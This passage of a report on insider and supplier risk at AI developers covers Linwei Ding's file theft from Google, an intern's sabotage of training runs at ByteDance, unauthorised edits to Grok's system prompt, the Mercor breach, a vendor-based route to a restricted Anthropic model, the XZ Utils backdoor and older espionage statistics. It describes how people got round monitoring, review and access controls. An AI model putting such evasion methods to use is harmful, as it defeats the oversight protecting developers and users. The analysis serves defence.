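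The two sides' statements about trade secrets are compatible, because a recording can contain a secret even if there is no evidence that the person who made it planned to pass it on. Alfozan was a recruited insider only if somebody outside OpenAI asked him for information, which prosecutors have not alleged. A Saudi job offer is weak evidence of such a request, because governments and companies everywhere compete for AI engineers.

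### Linwei Ding and Google's data-centre files

Linwei Ding is the only defendant in this group convicted by a jury. Google hired him as a software engineer in 2019, and he worked on software for the data centres where it trains and runs AI models. The job gave him legitimate access to confidential documents about the equipment in them.

According to the indictment, Ding began uploading such documents to a personal cloud account in May 2022. In June, the head of a Chinese technology startup emailed him and offered him the post of chief technology officer, the first outside approach that prosecutors describe. By the following spring, he had founded his own company in China and was its chief executive. He did not tell Google about either role.

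Over about a year he copied more than 1,000 files describing the design of Google's AI chips, the systems built around them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together on one task. The files contained secrets about how to build and run an AI supercomputer, but no finished model.

Google monitored transfers from its network, but Ding evaded this for a long time without hacking, by changing the form of the documents before he uploaded them. While he was in China, he also had a colleague scan his badge at a Google building as a favour, so that he appeared to be at work.

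In December 2023 Google noticed more uploads and questioned Ding. He said he had wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had kept no confidential material. He resigned later that month. Google relied on his statement for several weeks. After learning that he had appeared at an investors' event in Beijing as the head of his own company, it searched its older logs and found the uploads that had started 19 months earlier.

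At trial, Ding's lawyers argued that the documents could not be trade secrets because thousands of Google employees could open them. The jury rejected this argument and in January 2026 convicted him on seven counts of stealing trade secrets, each carrying up to 10 years in prison, and seven of economic espionage, each carrying up to 15. Wide access is still a real weakness, because it makes it harder to notice one person reading too much, and a company may later have to convince a court that it took reasonable steps to keep the material secret.

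To prove economic espionage under US law, prosecutors must show that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body it controls. They do not have to show that the government asked for the theft. Ding had applied to a Chinese state-backed talent programme and had written about helping the country build its computing infrastructure. This evidence supports the verdict, but it does not show that he was anyone's agent when he started copying.

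### Xuechen Li and xAI

xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, sued its former engineer Xuechen Li in federal court in August 2025. Li had joined in early 2024 and helped to develop and train Grok. According to xAI, his work covered most parts of its technology, so he could open far more than a specialist on one team could.

Li had accepted a job at OpenAI. xAI alleges that in late July 2025, days before he resigned, he copied confidential files from his work laptop to a personal account and then tried to hide that he had done so. He had recently sold about $7 million of xAI shares. When he left, he signed a statement that he had returned the company's material.

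xAI says that it found the copying about two weeks after his resignation, in a routine review of security logs, and that Li admitted taking files when he met the company with his lawyer. In September 2025 a judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI. That order was an emergency measure to prevent harm while the case went on. It was not a finding that he had stolen anything, and the public allegations should be read with that in mind.

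xAI filed a separate lawsuit against OpenAI later that September, claiming that OpenAI had hired Li and other employees to obtain xAI's secrets. OpenAI denied wanting or using them. In February 2026 the judge dismissed the complaint because xAI had not alleged enough about what OpenAI itself had done, but allowed xAI to amend it. An employer that hires a rival's engineer gains what the engineer knows, even if no files are taken, and courts have to distinguish this lawful advantage from theft.

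Li and Ding both signed assurances when they left or were about to leave, but both companies learned more from their own logs than from the signed documents. Such a document may help in a later lawsuit, but it does little to stop a person who has already decided to take something.

### Sabotage at ByteDance

ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, accused an intern of damaging a model. He worked on its advertising technology team and had access to the shared computers that colleagues used to train models.

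ByteDance said in October 2024 that an intern had maliciously interfered with the training runs of a research project. The company had dismissed him that August and informed his university. It said he denied responsibility and blamed other people. Chinese press accounts attributed the interference to a dispute over computing resources, and there was no suggestion that an outsider had persuaded him to do it.

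Rumours spread that the sabotage had affected more than 8,000 chips and cost tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called these figures seriously exaggerated and said that its commercial products and large language models had not been affected. In November 2024 it sued the intern in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million, and a public apology. The sum suggests a serious loss to one research team, though the amount a company claims may not match the actual damage.

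If ByteDance's account is right, the intern could disrupt other people's training runs despite his junior position, because researchers who share machines and code often have to trust each other's changes. Training runs also commonly fail for innocent reasons, so a team may spend weeks looking for a bug before anyone suspects a colleague.

### Unauthorised changes to Grok

The quickest way to alter a chatbot is to edit its system prompt, the written instructions a company gives the model before each conversation. This doesn't require retraining the model, and changing one sentence can change the answers to millions of users within minutes.

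This happened twice at xAI in 2025. In February, users found that Grok's instructions told it to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI removed the instruction. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said that an employee had added it without asking anyone, believing it would help. By this account, nobody outside the company was involved.

The second change came early on 14 May. Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when users on X, Musk's social network, asked it about unrelated subjects. xAI said that an unauthorised modification had directed Grok to give a specific answer on a political topic, in breach of the company's policies. Its statement did not name the person responsible, give a motive or show whether the person acted alone.

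xAI already had a review process for such changes, and said that someone had circumvented it in May. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts, to add checks so that employees could not change them without review, and to set up a team that would watch Grok's answers around the clock. A rule that two people must approve a change is of limited use if one person can technically make the change anyway.

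Users noticed both alterations because the results were obvious or because they could extract the instructions from the model. A more careful saboteur would make a change that is harder to notice, such as a backdoor. The Grok incidents are therefore good evidence that one employee could change a widely used model, but they provide little evidence about how quickly a company would detect a change meant to last.

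### Approaches to people at Nvidia and Palantir

Two further cases concern contact with people, but no one has publicly alleged that the contact led to a theft of AI technology. The cases involve Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that large AI models run on, and Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments and companies. Both are suppliers to the technology industry more than developers of large models.

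Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, resigned in November 2026 after press reports about his personal conduct, including a reported relationship with someone suspected of ties to Chinese intelligence. The board reinstated him on 23 November, less than two weeks later, according to NPR's *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (November 2026). Citing input from the US government, the board said his return posed no national security risk.

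Huang disputes that the person is a Chinese asset. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, he apologised for falling short of company standards, according to *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (PBS News, December 2026). A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Newsweek, December 2026), but lawmakers signalled that they would continue to investigate.

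The public facts therefore do not establish that there was an intelligence operation, let alone a successful one. The case does illustrate why such risks are harder to manage with the most senior staff. A company can ask an engineer to report a close contact who may work for a foreign intelligence service, and can reduce the engineer's access while it checks. This is much harder with a chief executive, whose private life affects the share price and whom only the board can discipline. The board in this case also needed the government's help to judge the risk, since a company usually cannot find out on its own whether someone works for a foreign intelligence service.

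US worries about espionage in Silicon Valley grew after a Russian was charged with stalking Palantir staff, according to Constantin, who lists the case alongside the OpenAI bug and the Nvidia affair. The charge is an allegation of stalking, and does not imply that any employee gave information away or that a government was behind it. Staff may first notice an attempt outside the office, where the company's logs and cameras record nothing, so the company will hear of it only if they report it.

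### No confirmed theft of weights

The International AI Safety Report found that, as of December 2025, no theft of model weights had been publicly confirmed, and none of these cases changes that. Ding took designs and software, OpenAI has no indication that Alfozan accessed its weights, and the Nvidia allegations do not involve a model file.

The two leaks that RAND counted are the nearest exceptions. In early 2023 Meta shared the weights of its first LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within days somebody had posted them on a public forum. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared online. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an over-enthusiastic employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed copy of an older model. If his account is right, the leaker was an insider at a customer rather than at Mistral, and seems to have had no buyer or foreign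 intelligence service in mind. Neither company lost its most valuable secret model, which may be why the leaks attract less attention than an outright theft would.

### Initiative, recruitment and timing

In six incidents, an employee allegedly took or altered something. The available accounts suggest that the employee acted on their own initiative in three of them: Ding's copying, the sabotage at ByteDance and the February change to Grok. The other three are unresolved. Prosecutors have left Alfozan's motive open, xAI and OpenAI dispute the circumstances of Li's move, and xAI has not explained who was behind the May change to Grok.

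No court has found, in any of the six cases, that an outsider recruited the employee to steal or sabotage. None of the cases is publicly known to have involved copying a model's weights, though the ByteDance intern may have affected the weights of research models by disrupting their training.

Six publicly known incidents are a poor test of the experts' high scores for bribery and planted candidates, even though these counts seem to conflict with them. Nobody in these incidents was simply deceived, although experts rated deception as the easiest method. Prosecutors charge people who knew what they were doing. An employee who falls for a trick is a victim, and usually appears in the record of an intrusion, if at all. Breaches through suppliers, and applicants with false identities, appear in other kinds of records.

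In all three cases of alleged copying or recording, the man had a position or a job offer elsewhere: Alfozan at a venture capital firm, Ding at two Chinese startups and Li at OpenAI. A company can therefore reasonably look more closely at what an employee has been downloading when that employee has outside work or is about to leave. Either circumstance alone is weak grounds for suspicion, since engineers in this industry change jobs often and many advise or invest in other companies.

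Hiring checks would probably have achieved less. Ding had worked at Google for about three years before he began copying files, and the first approach that prosecutors describe came later. Alfozan had a long and ordinary career at well-known American companies. A physical sweep or a review of logs exposed them, and allegedly Li. Detection took between two days, for a device in a room, and 19 months, for files in a cloud account.

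## Contractors, data labellers and suppliers: incident reports

Many people who work on AI models are not employed by the developer. They write training examples from home, test models for an outside firm, or maintain free software that the developer's engineers build on. In several of the incidents involving them, the AI company learned of the problem from a supplier or a journalist, with little help from its own logs.

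### How AI companies buy labelling

A developer that needs thousands of expert answers to medical or legal questions usually orders them from a labelling firm, such as Scale AI, Surge AI or Mercor. The firm recruits annotators itself or passes some of the work to subcontractors. The annotators are often freelancers paid by the hour or by the task.

Each company in a contracting chain keeps part of the fee. TIME reported in January 2023 that OpenAI had agreed to pay the labelling firm Sama $12.50 an hour for work in Kenya, where labellers took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour. Sama said the fee also had to cover its other costs. In 2025 WIRED reported that GlobalLogic, a Google contractor, paid some of its own raters $28 to $32 an hour, while raters hired through subcontractors got $18 to $22 for the same work.

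Contracts vary, but each party usually knows much more about its immediate neighbour than about anyone further along.

| Link | What it usually knows | What it often does not know |
|---|---|---|
| AI company | The labelling firm, the contract and the finished data | Annotators' names and locations; which subcontractors took part |
| Labelling firm | Each account's test scores, hours and payment details | Whether the account holder does the work; how carefully a subcontractor hires |
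| Subcontractor | Its workers, sometimes in person | What the data is for |
| Annotator | The instructions and their own examples | Whose model they are training, and who checks the work |

凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language feature, follows an out-of-work writer under the pseudonym Katya. A recruiter's LinkedIn post led her to Mercor, where an AI interviewer questioned her over video. Mercor's offer required her to sign a contract, undergo a background check and install monitoring software on her computer. She joined several hundred people writing sample questions for a chatbot, ideal answers, and long lists of criteria for judging an answer. Managers called the AI developer only "the client" and did not say what the project was for.

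This secrecy gives the developer some protection, because annotators who don't know whose model they are training have less to sell, but it also gives them less reason to feel loyal to the developer. Katya's project stopped two days after she started, and a manager cancelled it a few days later. Her next offer arrived on a Sunday evening, with an introductory video call 45 minutes after she signed. A freelancer on those terms loses little if the platform closes the account, and a supervisor who has known someone for two days cannot tell when they start behaving unusually. Katya had also thought the first advertisement and the interview page were a scam, so annotators may find it hard to tell a false recruiter from a real one.

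Low pay may make a bribe more tempting, but pay varies widely in this work. EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* mentions a radiologist who earned about as much in an hour as another contractor did in a week. The better-paid annotators include professionals who have lost their jobs, underemployed writers and people with full-time jobs elsewhere, according to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026). The last group matters for secrecy because their main employer may compete with the client. Katya liked the work and thought it paid well.

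### Traded accounts and spam

A labelling firm can check a worker's passport and face at sign-up, but after that its managers mostly see the account, not the person using it. Business Insider reported in 2025 that people were buying, selling and renting such accounts in Facebook groups. Platforms offer some projects only in certain countries or to people who have passed a test, so a verified account is worth money to somebody who doesn't qualify.

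Most account buyers probably just want the wages. But an attacker could use the same market to place an insider, who would start work with another person's clean background check. The seller might never learn who was using the account.

Labelling firms also struggle with spam, their term for careless or fake work. *Inc.* magazine reported in June 2025, citing internal Scale AI documents, that contributors to a Google project had submitted gibberish, false statements and AI-generated text in 2023 and 2024. Scale disputed the story and said it had safeguards to remove spam before customers received anything. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West estimated in 2023 that 33% to 46% of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk used a language model for a summarising task, though they tested only a few dozen people.

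A firm that catches most spam from workers rushing to finish may still miss a saboteur who tries to pass review by writing mostly good answers and corrupting only a few.

A client can make traded accounts less useful by writing a contract that requires the labelling firm to repeat live identity checks at unannounced times and to pay only into a bank account in the verified person's name. Someone who sells an account could still take the checks and pass on the wages, but would have to stay involved every week.

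### Scale AI's open documents

In June 2025 Business Insider found that Scale AI kept working documents for Meta, Google and xAI in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. Its reporters viewed 85 of them, totalling thousands of pages. Some contained confidential instructions for training the clients' chatbots. Others listed contractors' names and private email addresses, and at least one recorded which workers were considered good and which were suspected of cheating.

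*Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* (Ticong, 2025) reports that some of the files were also editable. A change to the instructions could affect the work of every annotator who follows them. There is no public report that anyone did this, and Scale could check because Google Docs keeps earlier versions.

The lists of workers would also have helped an attacker find the right person to bribe, which is otherwise hard because annotators are scattered and anonymous. The lists gave names, private addresses and notes about who might be cheating, and an attacker could have used some of this for blackmail.

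Scale said it was investigating and had disabled public sharing from the systems it manages. There was no sign of a hack. Disabling public sharing from the start would have prevented the exposure, and a client can require by contract that only named accounts can open its material. With named accounts, Scale would have had to add and remove thousands of freelancers by hand or build a tool to do it, which may be why it used open links.

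### The breach at Mercor

An attacker can also get into a labelling firm without approaching its workers. In March 2026 a hacking group called TeamPCP planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free software library that connects applications to AI services. The code collected login credentials from the computers that installed it. The labelling firm Mercor confirmed that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, Fortune).

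Lapsus$, an extortion gang known for tricking staff into giving up their logins, then claimed to have taken as much as four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records. It published samples that appeared to contain internal Slack messages, support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. The four-terabyte figure is the gang's own, and Mercor did not answer Fortune's questions about the claims.

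The most valuable material for AI companies was probably information about how they train their models. According to unconfirmed reports, the hackers reached some clients' datasets and details of their secret projects. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and that OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations. Those reactions suggest the clients took the possible exposure seriously, but do not establish what the hackers obtained.

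The breach exposed contractors' personal data, and at least seven class-action lawsuits followed. OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026) lists biometrics and computer screenshots among the exposed material. Mercor had collected at least some of this for identity checks and monitoring. If a labelling firm films its workers' faces to verify their identity, hackers who steal the recordings could use them to help someone pose as a worker.

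The early accounts describe copied data, and none reports altered training data. This is only mildly reassuring, because the accounts date mostly from April, when Mercor's outside investigators were still working. Someone who steals a login with write access to a database can change records as well as read them. To detect such changes, the firm would have to compute a digital fingerprint of each example when the annotator submits it, then check the example against that fingerprint at delivery.

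Mercor has since raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, double its earlier value, according to TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation*. The company counts more than five million experts in its network, too many for any client to vet itself.

LiteLLM's maintainers removed the malicious code within hours of its discovery. If Mercor had waited several days before installing new versions of outside software, except for urgent security fixes, it would probably have avoided the attack. A contract could also have limited the damage by requiring Mercor to delete screenshots and face scans after a fixed period and to store each client's instructions separately.

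### Access to Mythos Preview through a vendor

The stolen Mercor data appears to have helped a different group gain access to an Anthropic model within weeks. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws, and offered it only to selected organisations. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had begun using it without authorisation on the day of the announcement.

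One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor. This person had permission to use Anthropic's models and related software because of contract work evaluating them, according to passages from the Bloomberg article quoted in a forum post by Tymoteusz S. The group guessed the new model's online address from the format of earlier addresses, which the Mercor breach had exposed. IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) describes the techniques as ordinary and well known.

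Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It had no evidence that the access went beyond that vendor or affected its own core systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. The statement confirms an investigation and a vendor's involvement, but the other details of the incident come from Bloomberg's source, who also supplied screenshots and gave a live demonstration of the model.

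The group could send requests to Mythos but did not have its weights, so Anthropic could still cut off the group's access. The group reportedly acted out of curiosity and did not use the model for cyberattacks. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported an estimate by David Lindner, a security executive at Contrast Security, that thousands of people at the approved companies had access, which made a leak nearly inevitable. Lindner also said that China must already have got in. He offered no evidence for this, but his reasoning is fair, since a state with better resources and a bribed contractor could probably do what hobbyists managed on the first day.

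An evaluator needs access only to the models its job requires. If Anthropic had tied each vendor account to a list of approved models and refused all others by default, the right address would have been useless to the group. The contract can support this by requiring the vendor to name everyone with a login and to report within a day when any of them changes projects or leaves.

### Mixpanel and other software vendors

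Some suppliers have no contact with models but hold information that would help an attacker deceive people. Mixpanel, an analytics company, recorded how developers used the website where they manage their OpenAI accounts. In November 2025, hackers got into some of Mixpanel's systems with a phishing text message, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users’ account data* (2025).

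According to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), Mixpanel noticed the intrusion by 9 November and told OpenAI that it was investigating, but did not hand over the affected dataset until 25 November. The data included customers' names, email addresses, approximate locations and account numbers, but not chats, passwords, payment details or the keys that give software access to OpenAI's models. In December OpenAI clarified that the breach had also affected some ChatGPT users, such as people who had written to its help centre.

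OpenAI warned those affected to expect convincing phishing messages. A stranger who knows a developer's name, employer and account number can write a believable fake warning about that account, and developers often hold keys to their companies' systems. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel, began wider security reviews of its vendors and raised its requirements for all vendors.

An analytics firm can count visits without knowing who the visitors are. If OpenAI had sent Mixpanel random identifiers and kept the list linking them to names, the data the hackers stole would have been of little use for phishing. A contractual deadline for handing over affected data, such as 72 hours, would have let OpenAI warn its customers almost two weeks earlier.

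A security test in 2026 also took an indirect route and reached more sensitive material. The security firm Cathedral, taking part in Anthropic's programme for reporting vulnerabilities, attacked the outside software that Anthropic used for personnel, customer records and IT, rather than Anthropic's own systems. In under 12 hours, Cathedral's AI agent had found meeting notes, salaries, job offers and Slack messages about Anthropic's most advanced models, according to 虎嗅网's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026). Anthropic said that the test involved a limited number of systems and did not reach weights or code. Salary data is useful for choosing whom to bribe, and messages about models may contain algorithmic insights. Companies that guard their code closely may give their personnel systems much less attention.

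### Coinbase's bribed support agents

The clearest public case of criminals bribing contractors comes from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Its overseas customer support agents, some of whom worked for the outsourcing company TaskUs, could look up customers' accounts. Criminals offered agents cash to copy customers' account information. The criminals wanted a list of customers to call so they could pose as Coinbase and talk them into transferring their cryptocurrency.

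Coinbase said 69,461 people were affected, according to BeyondMachines. Security Affairs' *Coinbase disclosed a data breach after an extortion attempt* reports that the agents copied names, addresses, balances, transaction histories, images of identity documents and some internal training material. They did not obtain passwords or the means to move money, so the criminals still had to deceive the customers.

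The number of bribed agents is unclear, though Coinbase described them as a small group. TaskUs told Reuters that it had identified two people who illegally accessed a client's information and that a wider criminal campaign had recruited them. It also dismissed more than 200 staff from the Coinbase work, but there is no public evidence that most of them had taken money. Fortune (2025) reported in September that an amended class-action complaint names one employee in India as a central figure, but a court has not ruled on the plaintiff's allegations.

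Coinbase discovered the data theft in stages. Reuters reported that a TaskUs employee was caught photographing her work screen with a personal phone, and that Coinbase knew of a leak at the outsourcer by January 2025. Over several months, Coinbase also detected and dismissed agents who had opened records they did not need for their work. On 11 May, someone emailed Coinbase demanding $20 million in Bitcoin to keep the theft quiet. Coinbase concluded only after this email that the earlier incidents belonged to one campaign, according to Insurance Journal's *Coinbase Says Bribed Workers Leaked Data to Hacker Seeking $20 Million* (2025).

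Coinbase refused to pay, offered the same sum as a reward for information leading to arrests, and promised to reimburse the customers who had lost money. It estimated the total cost at $180 million to $400 million, according to Fortune (2025), which works out at roughly $2,600 to $5,800 for each person whose data the agents copied.

The monitoring detected individual agents but not the campaign, because each dismissal looked like a disciplinary matter and the pattern was visible only to someone who compared them. Coinbase could have made bribery less rewarding by letting agents open a customer's record only while that customer was in contact, and by hiding identity documents unless a supervisor approved access. TaskUs could have banned phones from the work floor, and the contract could have required it to report every suspected case of copying to one investigator at Coinbase.

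Like these agents, annotators work through intermediaries, often far from the client and for much less than its own staff earn, so a bribe that is small to the buyer may equal several months of their wages. The case is good evidence that outsiders can find such workers and that some will accept a bribe.

The criminals in the Coinbase case, however, could quickly turn stolen records into money, whereas labelling instructions have few buyers, mainly rival developers and governments. An annotator who wanted to corrupt a model would also have to keep getting bad examples past reviewers, while a support agent only had to copy what was on the screen. But many annotators work at home, where no colleague will notice a phone pointed at the screen. The Coinbase case is therefore better evidence of the risk that annotators will leak instructions than of the risk that they will poison data.

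### XZ Utils and the patient volunteer

AI companies also depend on people nobody in the industry hired. Most versions of the Linux operating system include XZ Utils, a free set of tools for compressing files. For years one unpaid developer, Lasse Collin, maintained XZ Utils almost alone.

In late 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending Collin useful improvements. The following spring, other, previously unknown accounts complained on the project's mailing list about slow progress and urged Collin to appoint another maintainer. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that XZ was an unpaid hobby, and mentioned that Jia Tan might take a bigger role. By early 2023 Jia Tan could approve changes, and soon afterwards was publishing new versions.

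In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version with a backdoor, which in ordinary software means a hidden way in. On some Linux systems, it would have let whoever held a secret key run commands through the program administrators use for remote login. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it in late March because logins on a test machine took about half a second longer than usual. By then the bad version had mainly reached test releases of Linux, not the stable ones most servers run.

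Nobody has publicly identified Jia Tan. Many researchers suspect that a state was responsible, because of the patience and skill involved, and that the complaining accounts were part of the same operation, but neither is proven. It is much better established that a placed insider spent more than two years doing good work while others, whether or not by arrangement, wore down the person in charge. A background check at the start would have found no history of wrongdoing.

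There was no employment contract to enforce, so the useful controls were technical. Part of the malicious code was in the packaged release that Jia Tan uploaded but not in the public source code. Linux distributors would have left out the piece that activated the backdoor if they had built the program directly from the public code. Requiring a second maintainer to approve each release would also have helped, but Collin had no one else to ask. A company that relies on such a project can pay for a second maintainer or lend it an engineer, which costs little compared with rebuilding every server after a compromise.

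## Spies outside the AI industry: historical cases and statistics

Six known incidents at AI developers are too few to show who is likely to betray an employer, or why. Researchers have studied hundreds of older cases in armed forces, government offices and ordinary companies. Those records have their own biases, but they cover enough cases to compare motives, jobs and recruitment methods.

### Americans who spied, 1947 to 2015

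The US Defense Department set up a research centre on personnel security, PERSEREC, in 1986, after the arrest of John Walker, a Navy radioman who had sold secrets to the Soviet Union for about 20 years. The centre keeps a database of American citizens who spied. Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947*, analysed the 209 people then in it, working mostly from press accounts, books and court papers. Most had been convicted, but she also included people who defected, died or made a plea deal if the evidence against them was clear. She grouped them by the year they started spying, because some went on for decades before anyone noticed.

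| Number of people | Started 1947–1979 | Started 1980–1989 | Started 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 68 | 74 | 67 |
| Civilians | 34 | 39 | 51 |
| Government contractors (included in civilians) | 8 | 8 | 14 |
| Held a security clearance | 51 | 50 | 37 |
| Held no clearance | 12 | 21 | 29 |
| Volunteered | 34 | 47 | 39 |
| Recruited by someone else | 33 | 27 | 27 |
| Money as only or main motive | 30 | 47 | 25 |
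| Divided loyalties as only or main motive | 15 | 13 | 24 |
| Disgruntlement as only or main motive | 12 | 5 | 10 |

Among spies for whom it is known how they began, about 58% volunteered, often by contacting a foreign embassy. Of the other 87, foreign intelligence services recruited 57 and friends or relatives recruited 30. Training staff to recognise a stranger's approach therefore prepares a company for a minority of these cases.

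Money was the most common main motive in all three periods, but among people who started after 1990 it was only slightly more common than divided loyalties, which Herbig defines as putting another country or a cause before the United States. Most of the 67 people in that group had several motives. Money played a part for 37 of them, divided loyalties for 30, a wish to please or help someone for 22, disgruntlement for 20 and a desire for recognition for 18. Researchers judged these motives without interviewing the spies, and some of the judgements rest on what a spy said after being caught.

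Coercion was the main motive for five people in the first group and for nobody who started after 1979. This seems inconsistent with RAND's 2024 ratings, in which experts scored extortion as high as bribery. Perhaps extortion is feasible but seldom used because frightened sources are unreliable. Victims who gave in and kept quiet would also be missing from the data.

In the latest group, payments are known for 50 people, and 34 of them received nothing. Across all three periods, about half of the unpaid spies were caught before they could hand anything over, so being unpaid doesn't mean they didn't want money.

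Two-thirds of the 209 had a security clearance, which is the government's permission to see classified information, granted after a background check. Of the 62 who did not, 21 worked with an accomplice who had access, and ten relied on what they remembered from an earlier job. The number without clearances has risen partly because what counts as espionage has changed, and the later cases include more people who broke export laws or acted as unregistered foreign agents.

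One couple in the database, Walter Kendall Myers and his wife Gwendolyn, combined several of these methods while spying for Cuba for 30 years. Cuban intelligence recruited the couple, then told Myers to look for a government job with access to secrets, which made him a placed insider. He became an analyst at the State Department, where he memorised documents or took notes, so he seldom needed to carry a document out of the building. Gwendolyn, who never held a clearance, transcribed the information at home.

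### Insiders in ordinary workplaces

The Insider Data Collection Study, published in 2013 by Britain's Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure (CPNI), covered about 120 cases, including leaks, fraud and sabotage as well as spying. In 76% of cases the employee acted on their own initiative after joining, while in 6% they had taken the job in order to do harm. Outsiders had recruited or exploited the employee in most of the rest.

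Permanent staff committed 88% of the acts, contractors 7% and agency or temporary workers 5%. Neither this study nor Herbig's gives contractors' share of the workforce, so these figures can't show whether contractors are safer. If contractors made up 7% of the workforce, they were as likely to offend as everyone else, and if they made up 3%, they were more than twice as likely.

*Understanding insider threats* (2015), from CPNI's successor, the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), lists personal problems, uncertain employment, poor management and ineffective grievance procedures among the things that raise the risk from people who had no bad intentions when they were hired. Line managers are often the first to notice these problems. Later guidance from CPNI (2021) also covers former employees and staff who cause harm unintentionally.

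A much larger American collection shows a similar pattern of recruitment. Carnegie Mellon University's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2017) covers about 1,100 people, mainly from federal criminal cases. Outsiders had recruited or induced 157 of them (14%), and in 29 of those cases the outsider was a competitor.

The share of recruits among Herbig's spies is three times as high, at 42%. This is probably because a spy needs someone to pass information to, whereas an employee who steals cash or wrecks a server does not. AI companies face both kinds of insider. Someone who sells model weights to a government resembles Herbig's spies, while an engineer who sabotages a colleague's training run is more like the insiders in the British cases.

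Insiders who attack their employers are more varied than the familiar picture of the bitter employee. Whitty (2018), in *Developing a conceptual model for insider threat*, examined 99 insider attacks in Britain by interviewing investigators, managers and coworkers who had known the attacker. She found several routes to an attack and several types of attacker, including the show-off, the addict and the career criminal, so a company that looks only for resentment would miss most of these people.

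### Why the known cases are a skewed sample

These studies include only cases that somebody noticed. For the same reason, the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2005), in *Insider Threats*, was unimpressed that most of the attackers in an earlier American study of insiders had been caught. He added that a disrupted network is far more noticeable than a theft. The same bias would make sabotage of a training run look more common, relative to quiet copying, than it really is.

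Studies' inclusion rules exclude more cases. *The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019) studied 83 people who took Defense Department material between 1985 and 2017. It counted only convictions and guilty pleas, which makes the facts more reliable but leaves out anyone who fled, died or could not be tried without exposing a secret source. CPNI's *Reducing Insider Risk* defines an insider as someone who exploits their access or intends to, so an employee who fell for a trick would not count.

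The way investigators catch spies also affects the recorded mix of volunteers and recruits. The FBI watches the embassies that volunteers are likely to visit, and several people in Herbig's study thought they were selling to a foreign government when the buyer was an undercover agent. Recruits are harder to find when a competent intelligence service has chosen, trained and discreetly paid them. The true share of recruited insiders may therefore be higher than 42%, though nobody can say by how much.

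### A theorist, a young physicist and a machinist

During the Second World War, the United States designed its first atomic bombs at a secret laboratory in Los Alamos, New Mexico, as part of the Manhattan Project. At least three people there passed information to the Soviet Union. They held very different jobs and apparently did not know the others were spying. All three started spying before 1947, so Herbig's figures do not include them.

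Klaus Fuchs was a senior theorist who had fled Nazi Germany as a young communist and become a British citizen. He offered his help to Soviet intelligence in 1941, while working on British bomb research. At Los Alamos he worked on implosion, which uses surrounding explosives to squeeze a plutonium core. He understood how the parts of the bomb fitted together, and in June 1945 he gave a courier a description of the whole device with its main dimensions.

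Theodore Hall was 18 when the laboratory hired him from Harvard. He worked on experiments measuring how implosion behaved, so he could explain the principle and the problems his colleagues had met. He knew less than Fuchs about the complete design. He volunteered to spy in October 1944, while on leave in New York. Much later, he said he had feared what would happen if only one country had the weapon.

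David Greenglass, an Army machinist, made parts for the shaped explosives. His brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg, recruited him through Greenglass's wife. Greenglass could supply rough sketches of the moulds he worked on and the names of colleagues who might be sympathetic. A courier paid him $500. His sketches were crude compared with Fuchs's report, but they had some value because Soviet officials, who worried that the Americans might be feeding them false information, could check one source against another.

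Vetting failed differently with each man. British security officers had a pre-war report that Fuchs was a communist, but they gave it little weight because it came from the Nazi authorities. The Americans relied on British vetting. Hall had hardly any past to investigate, and he decided to help the Soviets only after he had started work. Greenglass had belonged to a communist youth group, but the Army still sent him where it needed a skilled machinist.

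General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted each person to know only what their own task required. The laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, persuaded him to let the scientists discuss one another's problems, including at a weekly meeting. That openness probably sped up the design, but it also let Fuchs and Hall learn about work well beyond their own. Groves's rule worked better on Greenglass, who did not know what he was helping to build until his wife told him. She had heard it from Rosenberg.

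None of the three was caught at Los Alamos. American codebreakers later deciphered Soviet cables that pointed to Fuchs, who confessed in January 1950. His confession led the FBI to the courier, who led it to Greenglass. The cables also identified Hall, but he admitted nothing, and prosecutors could not use the secret decryptions in court. He never stood trial, so a study limited to convictions would leave out one of the most important atomic spies.

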